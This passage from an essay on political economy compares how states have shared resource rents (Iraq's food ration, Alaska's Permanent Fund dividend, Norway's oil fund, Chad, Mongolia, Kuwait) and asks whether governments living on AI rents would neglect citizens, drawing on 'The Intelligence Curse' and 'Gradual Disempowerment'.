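The American-led administration that replaced Saddam Hussein kept his ration system. Some of its officials wanted to pay cash instead, but in November 2003 its representative told a UN committee that nothing would change before an Iraqi government took over the following June, according to MERIP's *Iraqi Food Security in Hands of Occupying Powers* (2003). Few Iraqis had other income. The UN food agencies estimated in the summer of 2003 that around 60 per cent of the population was unemployed.

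Iraq had no reliable voter roll for the election of January 2005, so the electoral commission made one from the ration database. In late 2004, agents handed out registration sheets with the monthly food, and families checked that their names were correct. Whoever controlled the list could use it to find voters or to find people to punish.

Elected governments tried several times to replace or shrink the ration. They trimmed the basket in 2010. In November 2012 Nouri al-Maliki's cabinet decided to replace the ration with 15,000 dinars (about $13) per person a month, but reversed the decision within days after clerics, members of parliament and some of its allies objected. The fall in the oil price in 2014 renewed discussion of reform, but Krishnan, Olivieri and Ramadan (2019), in *Estimating the Welfare Costs of Reforming the Iraq Public Distribution System*, still called reform politically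 challenging.

Voters' interests explain much of this. In 2012 the ration supplied 74 per cent of poor people's calories, according to the World Bank. *Iraq's Universal Public Distribution System Utilization and Impacts During Displacement* reports that even the richest fifth got 45 per cent of their calories from it. A party that abolished the ration would have taken something from nearly every voter at once.

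Iraqis also had reason to doubt that cash would be as good. Inflation can erode a cash payment, as it did in Iran, but a sack of flour feeds the same number of people whatever the exchange rate. Krishnan and colleagues found that Iraq's other welfare programmes reached at most a fifth of the poor, so poor Iraqis had little else to rely on if the money did not arrive. According to Al Jazeera's *Iraq's sagging safety net*, the World Bank observed in 2005 that most Iraqis saw the ration as a way to pass oil revenue directly to citizens. People who see the ration as their share of the oil will not readily accept limiting it to the poor. The agents, who now number about 57,000, also have an interest in keeping it.

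The vote has protected the ration's existence better than its contents. Yearly funding ranges from three to five trillion dinars ($2.1–3.6 billion), depending partly on available cash, according to 964media. The WFP found that the government consistently distributed the full basket in 2021 and 2022, when oil revenue was high. In poorer years families have received less. In a World Bank survey, more than 80 per cent of households said a decline in rations had reduced their income.

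By a rough comparison, the basket has shrunk from $294 per person a year in about 2002 to about $114. Some of the 2002 prices may have included kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. The lower figure is calculated from Shafaq News' *Iraq loses $590M to fake food ration recipients*, which cites official figures of more than 4.4 million fictitious names on the database, costing the state roughly $500 million a year. An economist quoted in the article called today's allocations "miserable" beside the old basket of twelve items, and said that many people sell their rice because it is unfit to eat.

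The fictitious names also suggest that the list has become a poor instrument of control, since a government would struggle to monitor people through a list with millions of invented names. In 1991, by contrast, a family risked immediate exclusion for claiming a second card. The list may become more useful for control because the trade ministry has been replacing paper cards with electronic ones. PUKMedia's *Iraq Blocks 1.85 Million Names from Food Ration Cards Amid Digital Overhaul* reports that the ministry had blocked 1.85 million names and completed 85 per cent of the update, which it aimed to finish by the end of 2025.

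Iraqi governments have had more success removing some recipients from the ration than abolishing it. They excluded certain categories of people from June 2021, according to the Logistics Cluster, a UN-led group that coordinates aid deliveries. KirkukNow's *Despite low turnout for state-subsidized food basket* reported that at the end of 2022 they added sugar, oil, tea, milk and flour only for people on the welfare register. In October 2025 the trade minister, Atheer Al-Ghurairi, announced that people earning more than 1.5 million dinars (about $1,065) a month would lose the ration, 964media reports. The ministry has since said distribution is continuing on schedule and threatened legal action against people who spread false rumours about it.

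Excluding people with higher incomes would leave more money for those who need the food most. The ration would also have fewer defenders among the officials, professionals and business owners whom a government finds hardest to ignore.

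## Funds, dividends and legal rules meant to protect the public's share

Iraqi voters have kept the food ration from being abolished, but they have not stopped governments from reducing it when money is short. Other places with resource income have tried to protect the public's share with written rules that set up savings funds, define payment formulas and limit spending. How well such a rule protects people depends on who can change it and who can block changes.

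| Rule | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska: the state may not spend the fund's principal | Two thirds of both houses, then the voters | In force since 1976 |
| Alaska: a formula sets the yearly dividend | The governor, by veto, or a majority of legislators | Not followed since 2016 |
| Norway: spend about 3% of the oil fund a year | A majority in parliament | Kept, with exceptions in bad years |
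| Botswana: spend diamond income on investment | The government | Slipped over time |
| Chad: spend most oil income on health, schools and other priorities | A parliament loyal to the president | Rewritten about two years after oil exports began |
| Mongolia: pay every citizen cash from mining | Parliament | Ended after about two years |
| Kuwait: no borrowing from the Future Generations Fund | Parliament and the emir, then the emir alone | Ended by decree in 2026 |

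### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least 25 per cent of the state's royalties and other mineral income into a Permanent Fund. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed it, wanted to save for later generations and to keep politicians from wasting the expected oil money, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution lets the state invest the fund's principal but not spend it. But the earnings go into a separate reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary majority, and the dividend is paid from that reserve.

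Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, so the longest-standing residents would have received about twenty times as much as recent arrivals. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for treating residents unequally. Kuwait's naturalised citizens had no outside court to protect them in this way. Alaska's legislature then approved equal payments for everyone who had lived in the state for six months, and the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Historical Timeline* dates the first cheques, for $1,000, to June 1982.

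A formula in state law set later dividends:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) / eligible residents

Alaska's dividend formula takes 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that among residents. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 per cent said no. The vote was advisory, but the dividend followed the formula for 34 years in all.

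The oil price fell in 2014. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no state sales tax, so it had little other revenue. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of all legislators, who met in July but did not hold a vote on an override.

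State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment said that the fund's income should go to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should have moved automatically, without an appropriation that the governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017, without weighing the merits of the dividend itself. The state's constitution forbids earmarking revenue because its drafters wanted legislators and governors to choose priorities every year. The court held that the 1976 amendment's exception to this ban covered money going into the fund but not money coming out. The dividend therefore needs a yearly appropriation, which the governor can veto like any other spending.

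The formula is still in statute, but nobody has to follow it. The payment figures below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and, for the last two years, from state announcements. The formula amounts for 2024 to 2026 are estimates by politicians and reporters, published in the Juneau Empire and News From The States.

| Year | Paid to each person | Under the formula |
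|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About twice as much |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 of energy relief | About $3,500 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief | About $3,800 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation (Stone, 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). The first dividend was also $1,000, which would be worth about $3,300 today, according to the Juneau Empire. A later $1,000 dividend came with an extra $200 for energy relief (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). KSTK (2026) reported that the $200 came from oil revenue that rose because of the war with Iran.

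### Why Alaskans did not stop the cuts

Alaskans could vote out anyone who cut their dividend, so its decline needs explaining. Elections do seem to have some effect. Chilkat Valley News reports that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The pattern clearly holds for 2022, when each person got a record $3,284, and for 2024. But high oil prices also helped raise the 2022 dividend, and the $992 paid in 2020, an election year, was less than the dividend in 2019 or 2021.

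The main reason is probably that the dividend now competes with everything else the state provides. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year for dividends and other spending, and the fund pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 promising full dividends and never delivered one in eight years. According to Stone, his proposal for 2025, about $3,900 per recipient, would have drained more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund. Voters who wanted the full dividend would have had to accept worse schools, smaller savings or an income tax.

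Cutting Alaska's equal dividend takes the same amount from rich and poor residents. In 2026 a family of four received about $10,400 less than under the formula, a fifth of a $50,000 income but 2 per cent of a $500,000 one. In *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) argues that the cuts spare high earners, non-residents and oil companies from taxes they would otherwise have to pay. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the arithmetic is right. Richer Alaskans therefore have good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax.

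Attempts to guarantee the dividend and to end it have both failed. The state House rejected a constitutional guarantee in April 2024. In May 2026 it passed the budget containing the $1,200 payment by 21 votes to 19, with Republicans in the minority demanding more, the Miami Herald reported. The next month Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed replacing the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 a year for ever is worth $20,000, so he was offering about half the value of even the reduced dividend. He was not among the four candidates in November.

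Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won Alaska's race for governor with 50.8 per cent of the vote, according to *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026). He wants to amend the constitution's rules on the fund, and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a compromise that also raises new revenue. Keithley opposes merging the fund's two accounts without other changes, because the state could then spend principal, which it cannot touch now, to keep drawing money in years of poor earnings. But a merged account with a constitutional limit on yearly draws would protect the earnings too. Either change would need voters' approval, unlike the cuts to the dividend.

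Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, or 2 to 3 per cent of the population. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied its effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The share of Alaskans with jobs afterwards was about what the comparison predicted, while the share working part time was 1.8 percentage points higher. They suggest that some people worked less but that recipients' spending created jobs for others. A payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too small to live on, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a payment large enough to replace their wages.

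### Norway's spending rule

When drillers struck oil at the Ekofisk field in 1969, Norway was a long-established democracy with a working tax system and civil servants who could bargain with oil companies. The state taxes the companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns large stakes in the fields, and puts its net oil income into a fund that received its first deposit in 1996.

Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that they should spend, on average over time, only what the fund can be expected to earn after inflation. They put this at 4 per cent a year until 2017 and at 3 per cent since then:

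yearly transfer to the budget ≈ 0.03 × value of the fund

Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, and the country has 5.6 million people. An annual withdrawal of 3 percent is roughly $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 per person, and covers about a quarter of the central government's budget.

A government that keeps to the guideline must raise most of its money at home, so Norwegians still pay high taxes. Norway accepted this mainly for economic reasons. Spending oil money faster would push up wages and the currency and drive other exporters out of business, and pensions will still need paying when the oil has gone. But the taxes also preserve the fiscal contract, because the government still depends on what its people earn.

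The 3 per cent limit is a guideline, not a law. Oil income must by law go into the fund, and parliament must approve every transfer out of it, but a simple majority could vote to spend 10 per cent next year. The right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more, but after it joined the government in 2013, with its leader Siv Jensen as finance minister, that government lowered the limit from 4 to 3 per cent in 2017. Governments have exceeded 3 per cent in emergencies, such as the pandemic in 2020, and then come back below it. When war in Ukraine raised gas prices sharply in 2022, Norway saved most of the extra income. Politicians from several parties kept to the guideline without a court enforcing it, in full view of voters, who could read the fund's accounts.

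Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's 2006 study gives a reason to doubt that other countries could get the same results by copying the guideline. In their model, ambitious people choose between producing things and grabbing a share of the rent. Where courts and officials are honest, grabbing pays badly and resource income adds to production. Where they are not, the income draws talent into grabbing. They tested this on 87 countries, measuring resources as primary exports' share of national income and the quality of institutions from 0 to 1. Their estimate was approximately

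effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.3 + 15.4 × quality of institutions

A country where such exports are 30 per cent of national income grows about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical country where they are 10 per cent, if both score 0.5 for institutions. If both score 1, it grows about 0.2 points faster. The difference disappears at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the countries reached. The scores date from the early 1980s and the growth figures cover 1965 to 1990, so growth may have improved institutions in some countries, but the result still fits Norway.

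### Botswana after the diamond slump

Botswana built fairly good institutions while it was still poor. It has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. In 1967, before large-scale mining began, the government persuaded the country's tribes to transfer their mineral rights to the state. Diamond revenue then paid for roads, schools and clinics. The government set up a savings fund, the Pula Fund, in 1994, and adopted a guideline that mineral income should pay only for investment, which it defined to include education and health. The government had written the guideline itself and could ignore it, and over time it spent more of the mineral income on wages and other running costs.

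One party had governed Botswana for 58 years, so nobody knew whether it would leave office if it lost an election. In 2024, cheap laboratory-grown diamonds and weak demand roughly halved sales at Debswana, the mining company the state owns jointly with De Beers. That October, the ruling party won four of the 61 elected seats in parliament. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete, and Duma Boko replaced him.

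The new government raised the old-age pension by more than half in its first budget, although revenue was falling. In August 2025 Boko declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines. Pensioners notice an increase every month, while a shortage of medicines can build up for a long time before most voters learn of it. The change of government shows that Botswana's citizens had real bargaining power, which Kuwaitis and Qataris lack. They could use it to choose who made the cuts, but not to replace the lost diamond revenue. The country's foreign reserves, including the Pula Fund, came to less than $2,000 per person, compared with more than $350,000 in Norway's fund.

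### Chad's promise to the World Bank

Chad tried to import the restraint that it lacked at home. Oil companies wanted the World Bank to back a pipeline from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon, and the Bank wanted assurance that the money would reach the poor. In 1999, before it approved the project, Chad passed a law to govern the revenue. Royalties and dividends would go into an account in London. Chad would save a tenth for future generations and divide the rest:

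- 80 per cent to priorities such as health, schools, roads and rural development
- 15 per cent to the general budget
- 5 per cent to the region that produced the oil

A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve the spending. The law did not cover oil from new fields or the taxes on oil companies' profits, which later became a large part of the income.

Chad began exporting oil in 2003. In December 2005 parliament, which supported President Idriss Déby, abolished the savings fund, doubled the share for the general budget and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Déby threatened to stop the flow of oil, and the two sides reached a compromise within months. In September 2008 Chad repaid the roughly $66 million it owed on the pipeline, and the Bank withdrew from the project.

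Rebels reached the capital in 2006 and again in 2008, and another government facing that threat might also have moved money to the army. But the arrangement would probably have failed without the threat too, because of the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. The World Bank could demand a great deal while Chad needed its support to build the pipeline. Once the oil was flowing, the Bank could only threaten to withhold loans, which Chad needed less every year. Chadians could not enforce the arrangement in the Bank's place because they could not vote Déby out.

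### Mongolia's cash payments

Mongolia's competitive elections led parties to promise more than the country could afford. Before the 2008 election, one of the two main parties offered every citizen a million tugriks (about $860) from mining income, and the other offered 1.5 million. In 2009 the government set up a Human Development Fund. The fund began making cash payments in 2010, and these settled at 21,000 tugriks (about $17) a month.

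Alaska had begun by saving and paid its dividend from investment income. Mongolia's largest copper mine had not yet opened, so the government funded its payments partly with advances, including a Chinese company's payment for coal that had not been mined. The payments reduced poverty while they lasted. They ended around the June 2012 election, and the next government paid 20,000 tugriks a month for each child instead. Ying Yeung and Stephen Howes called the scheme "a cautionary tale" in 2015. Voters had rewarded both parties for promising too much, and afterwards the public had no fund or legal claim to keep the payments going.

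### Kuwait's fund for future generations

Kuwait's Future Generations Fund, like Alaska's fund, dates from 1976. A law passed that year required the government to pay a tenth of its revenue into the fund annually and barred it from using the money for the budget. According to Arab News' *Kuwaiti government to borrow from Future Generations Fund* (2026), Kuwait first tapped the fund in 1990, during Iraq's occupation. Parliament weakened the rule in 2020 by ending compulsory deposits in deficit years, but kept the ban on borrowing.

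On 1 September 2026, with parliament suspended and the war holding down exports, the emir ended the ban by decree. Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The cabinet must approve each loan and specify its purpose, return and repayment schedule.
- Borrowing in any year may not exceed the fund's average yearly return over the previous five audited years.
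- Total loans outstanding may not exceed 10 per cent of the fund's net assets.
- The fund has priority for repayment from state revenue, and only a law can reduce or cancel the debt.

If the fund holds about $1 trillion, the government could owe it up to $100 billion, or roughly $67,000 for every citizen. That would cover last year's deficit more than four times over. If the fund earned an average of 6 per cent, the yearly limit would let the government borrow $60 billion, more than twice that deficit.

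These limits stop a finance minister from quietly taking money or forgetting to pay it back, but they do not bind the emir who decreed them. Borrowing from savings during a war is reasonable, and an elected parliament might have agreed to it. A better test of the limits will come when exports recover and the government has to choose between repaying the fund and spending the money on people alive now.

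### Paying out the rent and taxing part of it back

Several economists would rather give the rent to citizens than rely on rules to restrain the governments that hold it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in 2003 that Nigeria share its oil revenue equally among its people. Nigeria had earned about $350 billion from oil since 1965, while the share of people living on less than a dollar a day had risen from about 36 per cent in 1970 to nearly 70 per cent in 2000. Paul Segal estimated in 2011 that if every developing country paid out its resource rents equally, the number of people worldwide living on less than that amount would fall by half to two thirds. His calculation assumes that the money would reach everyone and that governments could manage without it.

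Martin Sandbu and Todd Moss tried to answer the obvious question of who would then pay for clinics. In 2006 Sandbu suggested giving every citizen an account, crediting it with an equal share of the resource income, and having the government tax part of it back. Moss promoted a similar plan, which he called "oil to cash". Suppose the rent is $1,000 per person and the government needs $400 of it:

| | Government keeps $400 and pays out the rest | Government pays out $1,000 and taxes back 40% |
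|---|---|---|
| Citizen ends up with | $600 | $600 |
| Government ends up with | $400 | $400 |
| What citizens see | A gift of $600 | A tax of $400 |

The sums are identical, so any benefit must come from how people react to the tax. Gadenne found that Brazilian towns spent tax revenue better than grant money, which gives the idea some support, particularly if the reason was that residents noticed the taxes.

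But a tax on these accounts would give citizens much less bargaining power than an ordinary tax does, because the state holds the income first and could deduct the tax before paying anyone. Citizens would know exactly how much the government had taken but couldn't withhold it. That knowledge is useful if they can vote, but otherwise the government could lower the payment or remove people from the list of accounts, much as it could with a food ration.

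Critics reply that a ruler willing to give up control of the rent would probably have spent it well anyway, while those who waste it have no reason to agree. This overstates the barrier to adoption. Iran introduced a nearly universal payment in 2010 without anything like Norway's institutions, and Mongolia's politicians competed to offer one. Governments have adopted such schemes to win votes, to make another reform acceptable or to spend a windfall. The critics have a much stronger case about what happens after adoption, since Iran's government let inflation erode the payment's value and Mongolia's payment ended when the money ran short. A country may do best to start before its oil revenue arrives, when no minister or general yet depends on it, but this is no guarantee, as Chad also wrote its law before the oil arrived.

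### Laws, votes and minorities

Alaska's rule on the fund's principal has lasted longest. The constitution allows the principal to be spent only if the people who benefit from the fund agree, and Alaska's courts would enforce that requirement. Norway's guideline has no such legal force and has held because parties and voters supported it. Chad and Kuwait had detailed laws, but the people those laws were meant to protect could not remove a ruler who changed them.

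Voting kept Alaska's dividend in existence but not at its old size, and it did little to make Mongolia's parties save before they spent. Norway's voters could wait for the oil money because they had other income and had governed themselves for generations.

Law mattered most for people with few votes. Alaska's recent arrivals could not have outvoted the long-standing residents who would have gained from the 1980 dividend law, but they got an equal share because a federal court ordered it. The personal claims of Nauru's landowners worked in a similar way. In both places, the law could be effective only because the government accepted that it might lose in court. Kuwait's government no longer accepts this on citizenship.

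## What carries over from oil rents to AI rents

No country yet lives on AI rents, the profits above normal returns that would go to whoever owns or taxes advanced AI systems. Several writers expect a country living on them to treat its people much as oil states have. They have a good case on taxes, since a government funded by a few AI companies would need its citizens' money as little as Qatar's does. But AI differs from oil in ways that affect how long the government would keep providing for its citizens, and a few of these differences favour the citizens.

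### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever holds power. Advanced AI could remove the first reason in four steps:

1. AI does almost every job better and more cheaply than a person, so employers stop hiring.
2. Building such AI takes immense capital, so a few companies and their home states collect most of the income.
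3. Those states live on taxes from the companies, and educating people no longer raises revenue.
4. The states stop investing in their people, who have no wages to fall back on.

Drago and Laine argue that parents' lasting preference for human teachers, a common objection, will not help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They also suggest that if a rich country's government revenue came to look more like Saudi Arabia's, it would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

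The fourth step is too strong as a description of oil states. Drago and Laine write that such states have no reason to spend money on ordinary people, yet Qatar and the UAE employ about nine in ten working citizens. They accept Eibl and Hertog's finding that fear of revolt can lead autocrats to build welfare states, but give three reasons not to count on this happening. The government would still gain by neglecting people, it could return to repression later, and AI would help it spot opponents early and defeat them with autonomous drones. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

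If the claim about drones is right, AI would remove the fear that best explains Oman's schools and clinics. Other motives would remain, since Brunei's sultans have kept paying for such services for decades with little to fear. The oil record therefore supports only the conclusion that people in such a state would depend on what their rulers happened to want.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar argument in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. His remedy is to make AI tools cheap and train as many people as possible to use them, so that they can keep creating economic value. That would work as long as people using AI can do things that AI cannot do alone, but not after the full automation that Drago and Laine expect.

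### Losing influence before losing services

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, describes a slower process that nobody has to intend. People influence states through deliberate acts such as voting, but also because states need them to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system. A government that relies on human soldiers cannot treat the communities they come from too badly, and any soldier may refuse an order. But governments would have strong reasons to replace soldiers and officials with AI. Rival states would be doing so, software works around the clock, and AI officials would not build up their own power bases or object on moral grounds.

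Kulveit and his colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but voters have less and less effect on what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Qataris already live with something close to relative disempowerment, although they never had much voting power, and people in Equatorial Guinea have lived with something like absolute disempowerment.

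Some writers confuse lacking bargaining power with being poor. *Position*, the 2026 paper on taxing AI use, supports its warning by claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. This is wrong, and a reader who learns that Omanis live comfortably may dismiss the whole comparison, even though their present comfort is no evidence that it will last.

Redistribution can also add to the problem it is meant to solve. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, the state gains economic leverage over its citizens. Under Iraq's ration system, a family could resist a demand from officials more easily if it could replace part of its ration from another source. After full automation, many families would have no other source of income, and the state could threaten all of it instead of just their flour and rice.

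### Objections to the comparison

Drago and Laine's essays drew several objections online, some to using oil states as a precedent at all. One critic argued that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions saved Norway. Drago and Laine's side cited scholarship on how the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, including a 1997 book by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl. This work doesn't really answer the objection. Gadenne's study of Brazilian towns is a better answer because it compares places under the same national government.

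Another critic pointed out that oil keeps its value while its owner does nothing, whereas an AI developer that stops spending soon falls behind. The reply was that the claim is about incentives and holds even if AI doesn't behave like a mineral. But competition affects how much rent there is. If rival developers drive the price of AI down to its cost, there is no rent to tax. The gains then go to whoever can afford to use AI, and people without wages could afford very little.

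Others thought the essays focused on the wrong danger. They argued that AI that could do every job could also make weapons, so humanity might lose control of it before unemployment mattered. Coups, propaganda and lobbying might also cause harm faster than any change in economic incentives. Drago and Laine answered that a world that keeps control of AI will still have to deal with the curse, and that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. Kuwait gives some support to both sides. Its emir suspended parliament in a single day rather than through a slow economic process, but he would have found it harder if he had needed parliament to vote him taxes.

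AI may also replace fewer workers than the argument requires. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes both the intelligence curse and a more optimistic view, in which most workers retrain and do "AI-augmented" versions of their jobs. Governments would then keep taxing wages, so oil states would be a poor precedent.

### Oil and AI compared

| Feature | Oil states | States living on AI | Effect on citizens' security |
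|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, police and officials | Human | AI might replace many of them | Worse |
| Length of the boom | Fields run dry and prices swing | Income might keep growing | Better |
| Where the rent arises | Under one country's territory | In a few companies in one or two countries | Much worse elsewhere |
| Whether the source can leave | An oil field cannot | Companies can move profits abroad | Worse |
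| Other work for citizens | Jobs that foreigners now do | None after full automation | Worse |
| Political starting point | Mostly autocracies | Many are democracies | Better |

The most serious difference is probably that AI could replace human soldiers and officials. Rulers of oil states have always had to pay and trust armed people. In 2011 Qatar gave its largest pay rise to military officers, and Maduro gave his officers control of Venezuela's state oil company. If machines did this work, a ruler might need only the few people who controlled the machines. Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler with such a small coalition will reward its members privately and neglect everyone else.

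*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI would weaken authoritarian states. It says that AI agents lack the loyalty and sense of sacrifice that a strong state relies on, that outsiders can hack them, and that automation would leave a government with more redundant and disaffected citizens. These are real dangers for a ruler, but they do little for citizens. A foreign power that hijacked an army of drones would not necessarily use it to restore public services, and disaffected people have bargaining power only if they can act on their anger.

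It would help more if military AI refused to fire on crowds, as conscripts sometimes have. Drago and Laine expect companies to build systems that do what their owners ask. A government could choose to buy AI that refuses such orders, and a parliament could require it to, but the rulers most likely to use force against their people have the least reason to buy it.

A longer boom would help citizens. Nauru and Venezuela stopped providing for theirs because they ran out of money, and a state whose income kept growing could avoid that. But Drago and Laine argue that oil states try to develop other industries because they expect demand for oil to fall, and that this gives their people more economic weight. They connect Saudi Arabia's efforts to diversify with its attempts to reform its treatment of women. A government that expected AI income to last forever would have less reason to diversify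 or reform. A ruler could also still spend the growing income on something else, as Equatorial Guinea's did.

Most governments may have no AI rent to share. Oil producers took most of the rent from foreign companies in the 1970s because the wells were on their land. A country that hosts a data centre could seize the building, but it would still depend on foreign chips and software. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that the chip company Nvidia promotes to governments with the history of oil. The country opens up its land and resources and the company supplies the technology, but the government may have little control over how the technology uses those resources. People in countries without AI rents might come to depend on foreign aid funded by AI, much as Nauruans have depended on payments from a government they cannot vote out.

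Even the companies' home governments may struggle to collect the rent. *Position* describes how multinational companies avoid tax by moving intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and an AI model is an intangible asset. Bates and Lien argued that rulers offer the best terms to people who can move their wealth. An oil field can't be moved, but an AI company can threaten to leave, and it can also pay for election advertisements. A state that lived on AI rents might therefore keep a kind of fiscal contract, but with a few companies instead of today's taxpayers.

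Citizens of oil states can also look for other work when the state cuts back. Saudi Arabia has pushed private firms to hire citizens, and Venezuelans survived partly through private trade. After full automation, employers would not hire citizens at a wage they could live on.

Democracy is the best reason to expect AI-rich countries to do better than oil-rich ones. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The United States, where most leading AI companies operate, has competitive elections and courts that can rule against the government, while China, the other main producer, does not. The study is less reassuring about AI than about oil, because democracies such as Norway kept taxing their people's work after they found oil, and AI could reduce that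 revenue by replacing workers.

### More rent and less fear

In the earlier model of revolt, a ruler pays each citizen q·R/N − k, or nothing if that is negative. R/N is the rent per citizen, q is the chance that a revolt succeeds, and k is the cost to each participant. AI could both raise the rent and make a revolt less likely to succeed. k stays at $10,000 in the table.

| Rent per citizen | Chance that revolt succeeds | Transfer per citizen | Share of the rent |
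|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30% | $20,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | 30% | $290,000 | 29% |
| $1 million | 3% | $20,000 | 2% |
| $1 million | 1% | $0 | 0% |

If the rent grows tenfold, citizens gain as long as q, the chance of success, falls by less than a factor of ten. If q falls by exactly that much, they get the same $20,000, while the ruler keeps $980,000 per citizen instead of $80,000. If q falls to 1 per cent, they get nothing, even with ten times the rent. Surveillance could also raise k, since cameras that identify every protester make each one easier to punish. In the third row, raising k to $30,000 would reduce the transfer to zero.

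The model assumes that rulers respond only to fear. Suppose that a ruler would willingly give away a share g of the rent:

transfer per citizen = max(g·R/N, q·R/N − k)

If rents were $100,000 per citizen, a ruler who shared 2 per cent of them out of goodwill (g = 2 per cent) would give each citizen $2,000, which is too little to live on in a rich country. If rents were $1 million per citizen, the same ruler would give each citizen $20,000, even if revolt were impossible.

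### When provision costs almost nothing

That arithmetic supports a serious case for optimism. If a decent life costs $20,000 a year and rent reaches $10 million per citizen, rulers could pay for it with only 0.2 per cent of the rent. AI doctors and tutors might also make health care and schooling much cheaper. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay its people could fall behind rivals that did not, but a burden of 0.2 per cent would hardly slow it down.

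*AI and the Economy* (2026) presents a more conventional version. AI expands production, a larger economy yields more tax at unchanged rates, and governments can spend the extra money on education, research and infrastructure. This holds only if governments can tax the part of the economy that grows. *Position* borrows a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

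largest labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and owners receive 40 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most 37.5 per cent of GDP. If owners receive 90 per cent, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. GDP would have to quadruple for taxes on work to raise as much as before, so the government would need to tax profits or consumption instead.

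Living costs may not stay low either. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive while computing became cheap. If the cost of a decent life rose as fast as AI rents, the share of those rents needed to pay for it would not fall.

Resource-rent states test whether slight goodwill is enough, because basic provision has sometimes cost them very little. The rulers of Brunei and Qatar could afford to be generous and were, which supports the optimists. But Equatorial Guinea could have doubled its spending on health and schools by giving up less than a twentieth of its infrastructure budget, and it built a new capital instead. Turkmenistan stopped supplying free gas that cost about a tenth as much as an airport and a sports complex. Equatorial Guinea's rulers found grander things to buy as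 they grew richer, so there is no reason to treat g as fixed.

Some governments withhold benefits because they want people to go without them. Bahrain saved almost nothing by revoking the citizenship of 69 people, most of whom it left stateless. Even if rents had risen a hundredfold, the king would have been no more willing to pay for their benefits.

Generous outsiders cannot always make up for this. In 1991 the UN offered to let Iraq sell oil to buy food under its supervision, but Saddam Hussein refused for years while his people went hungry. Wealthy owners of AI companies might want to support people in poor countries, but they too would need the local government's permission.

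A rich democracy can also let an inexpensive benefit lapse. In 2021 the United States enlarged its child tax credit, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty and reduced food shortages among poorer families by about a quarter. It cost around $100 billion a year, less than half a per cent of GDP. Congress let the larger credit expire at the end of the year, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022, though other pandemic aid was ending too. Because the law had an end date, opponents could end the larger credit without passing a cut, simply by blocking a majority to extend it.

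### Who could repeal an AI dividend

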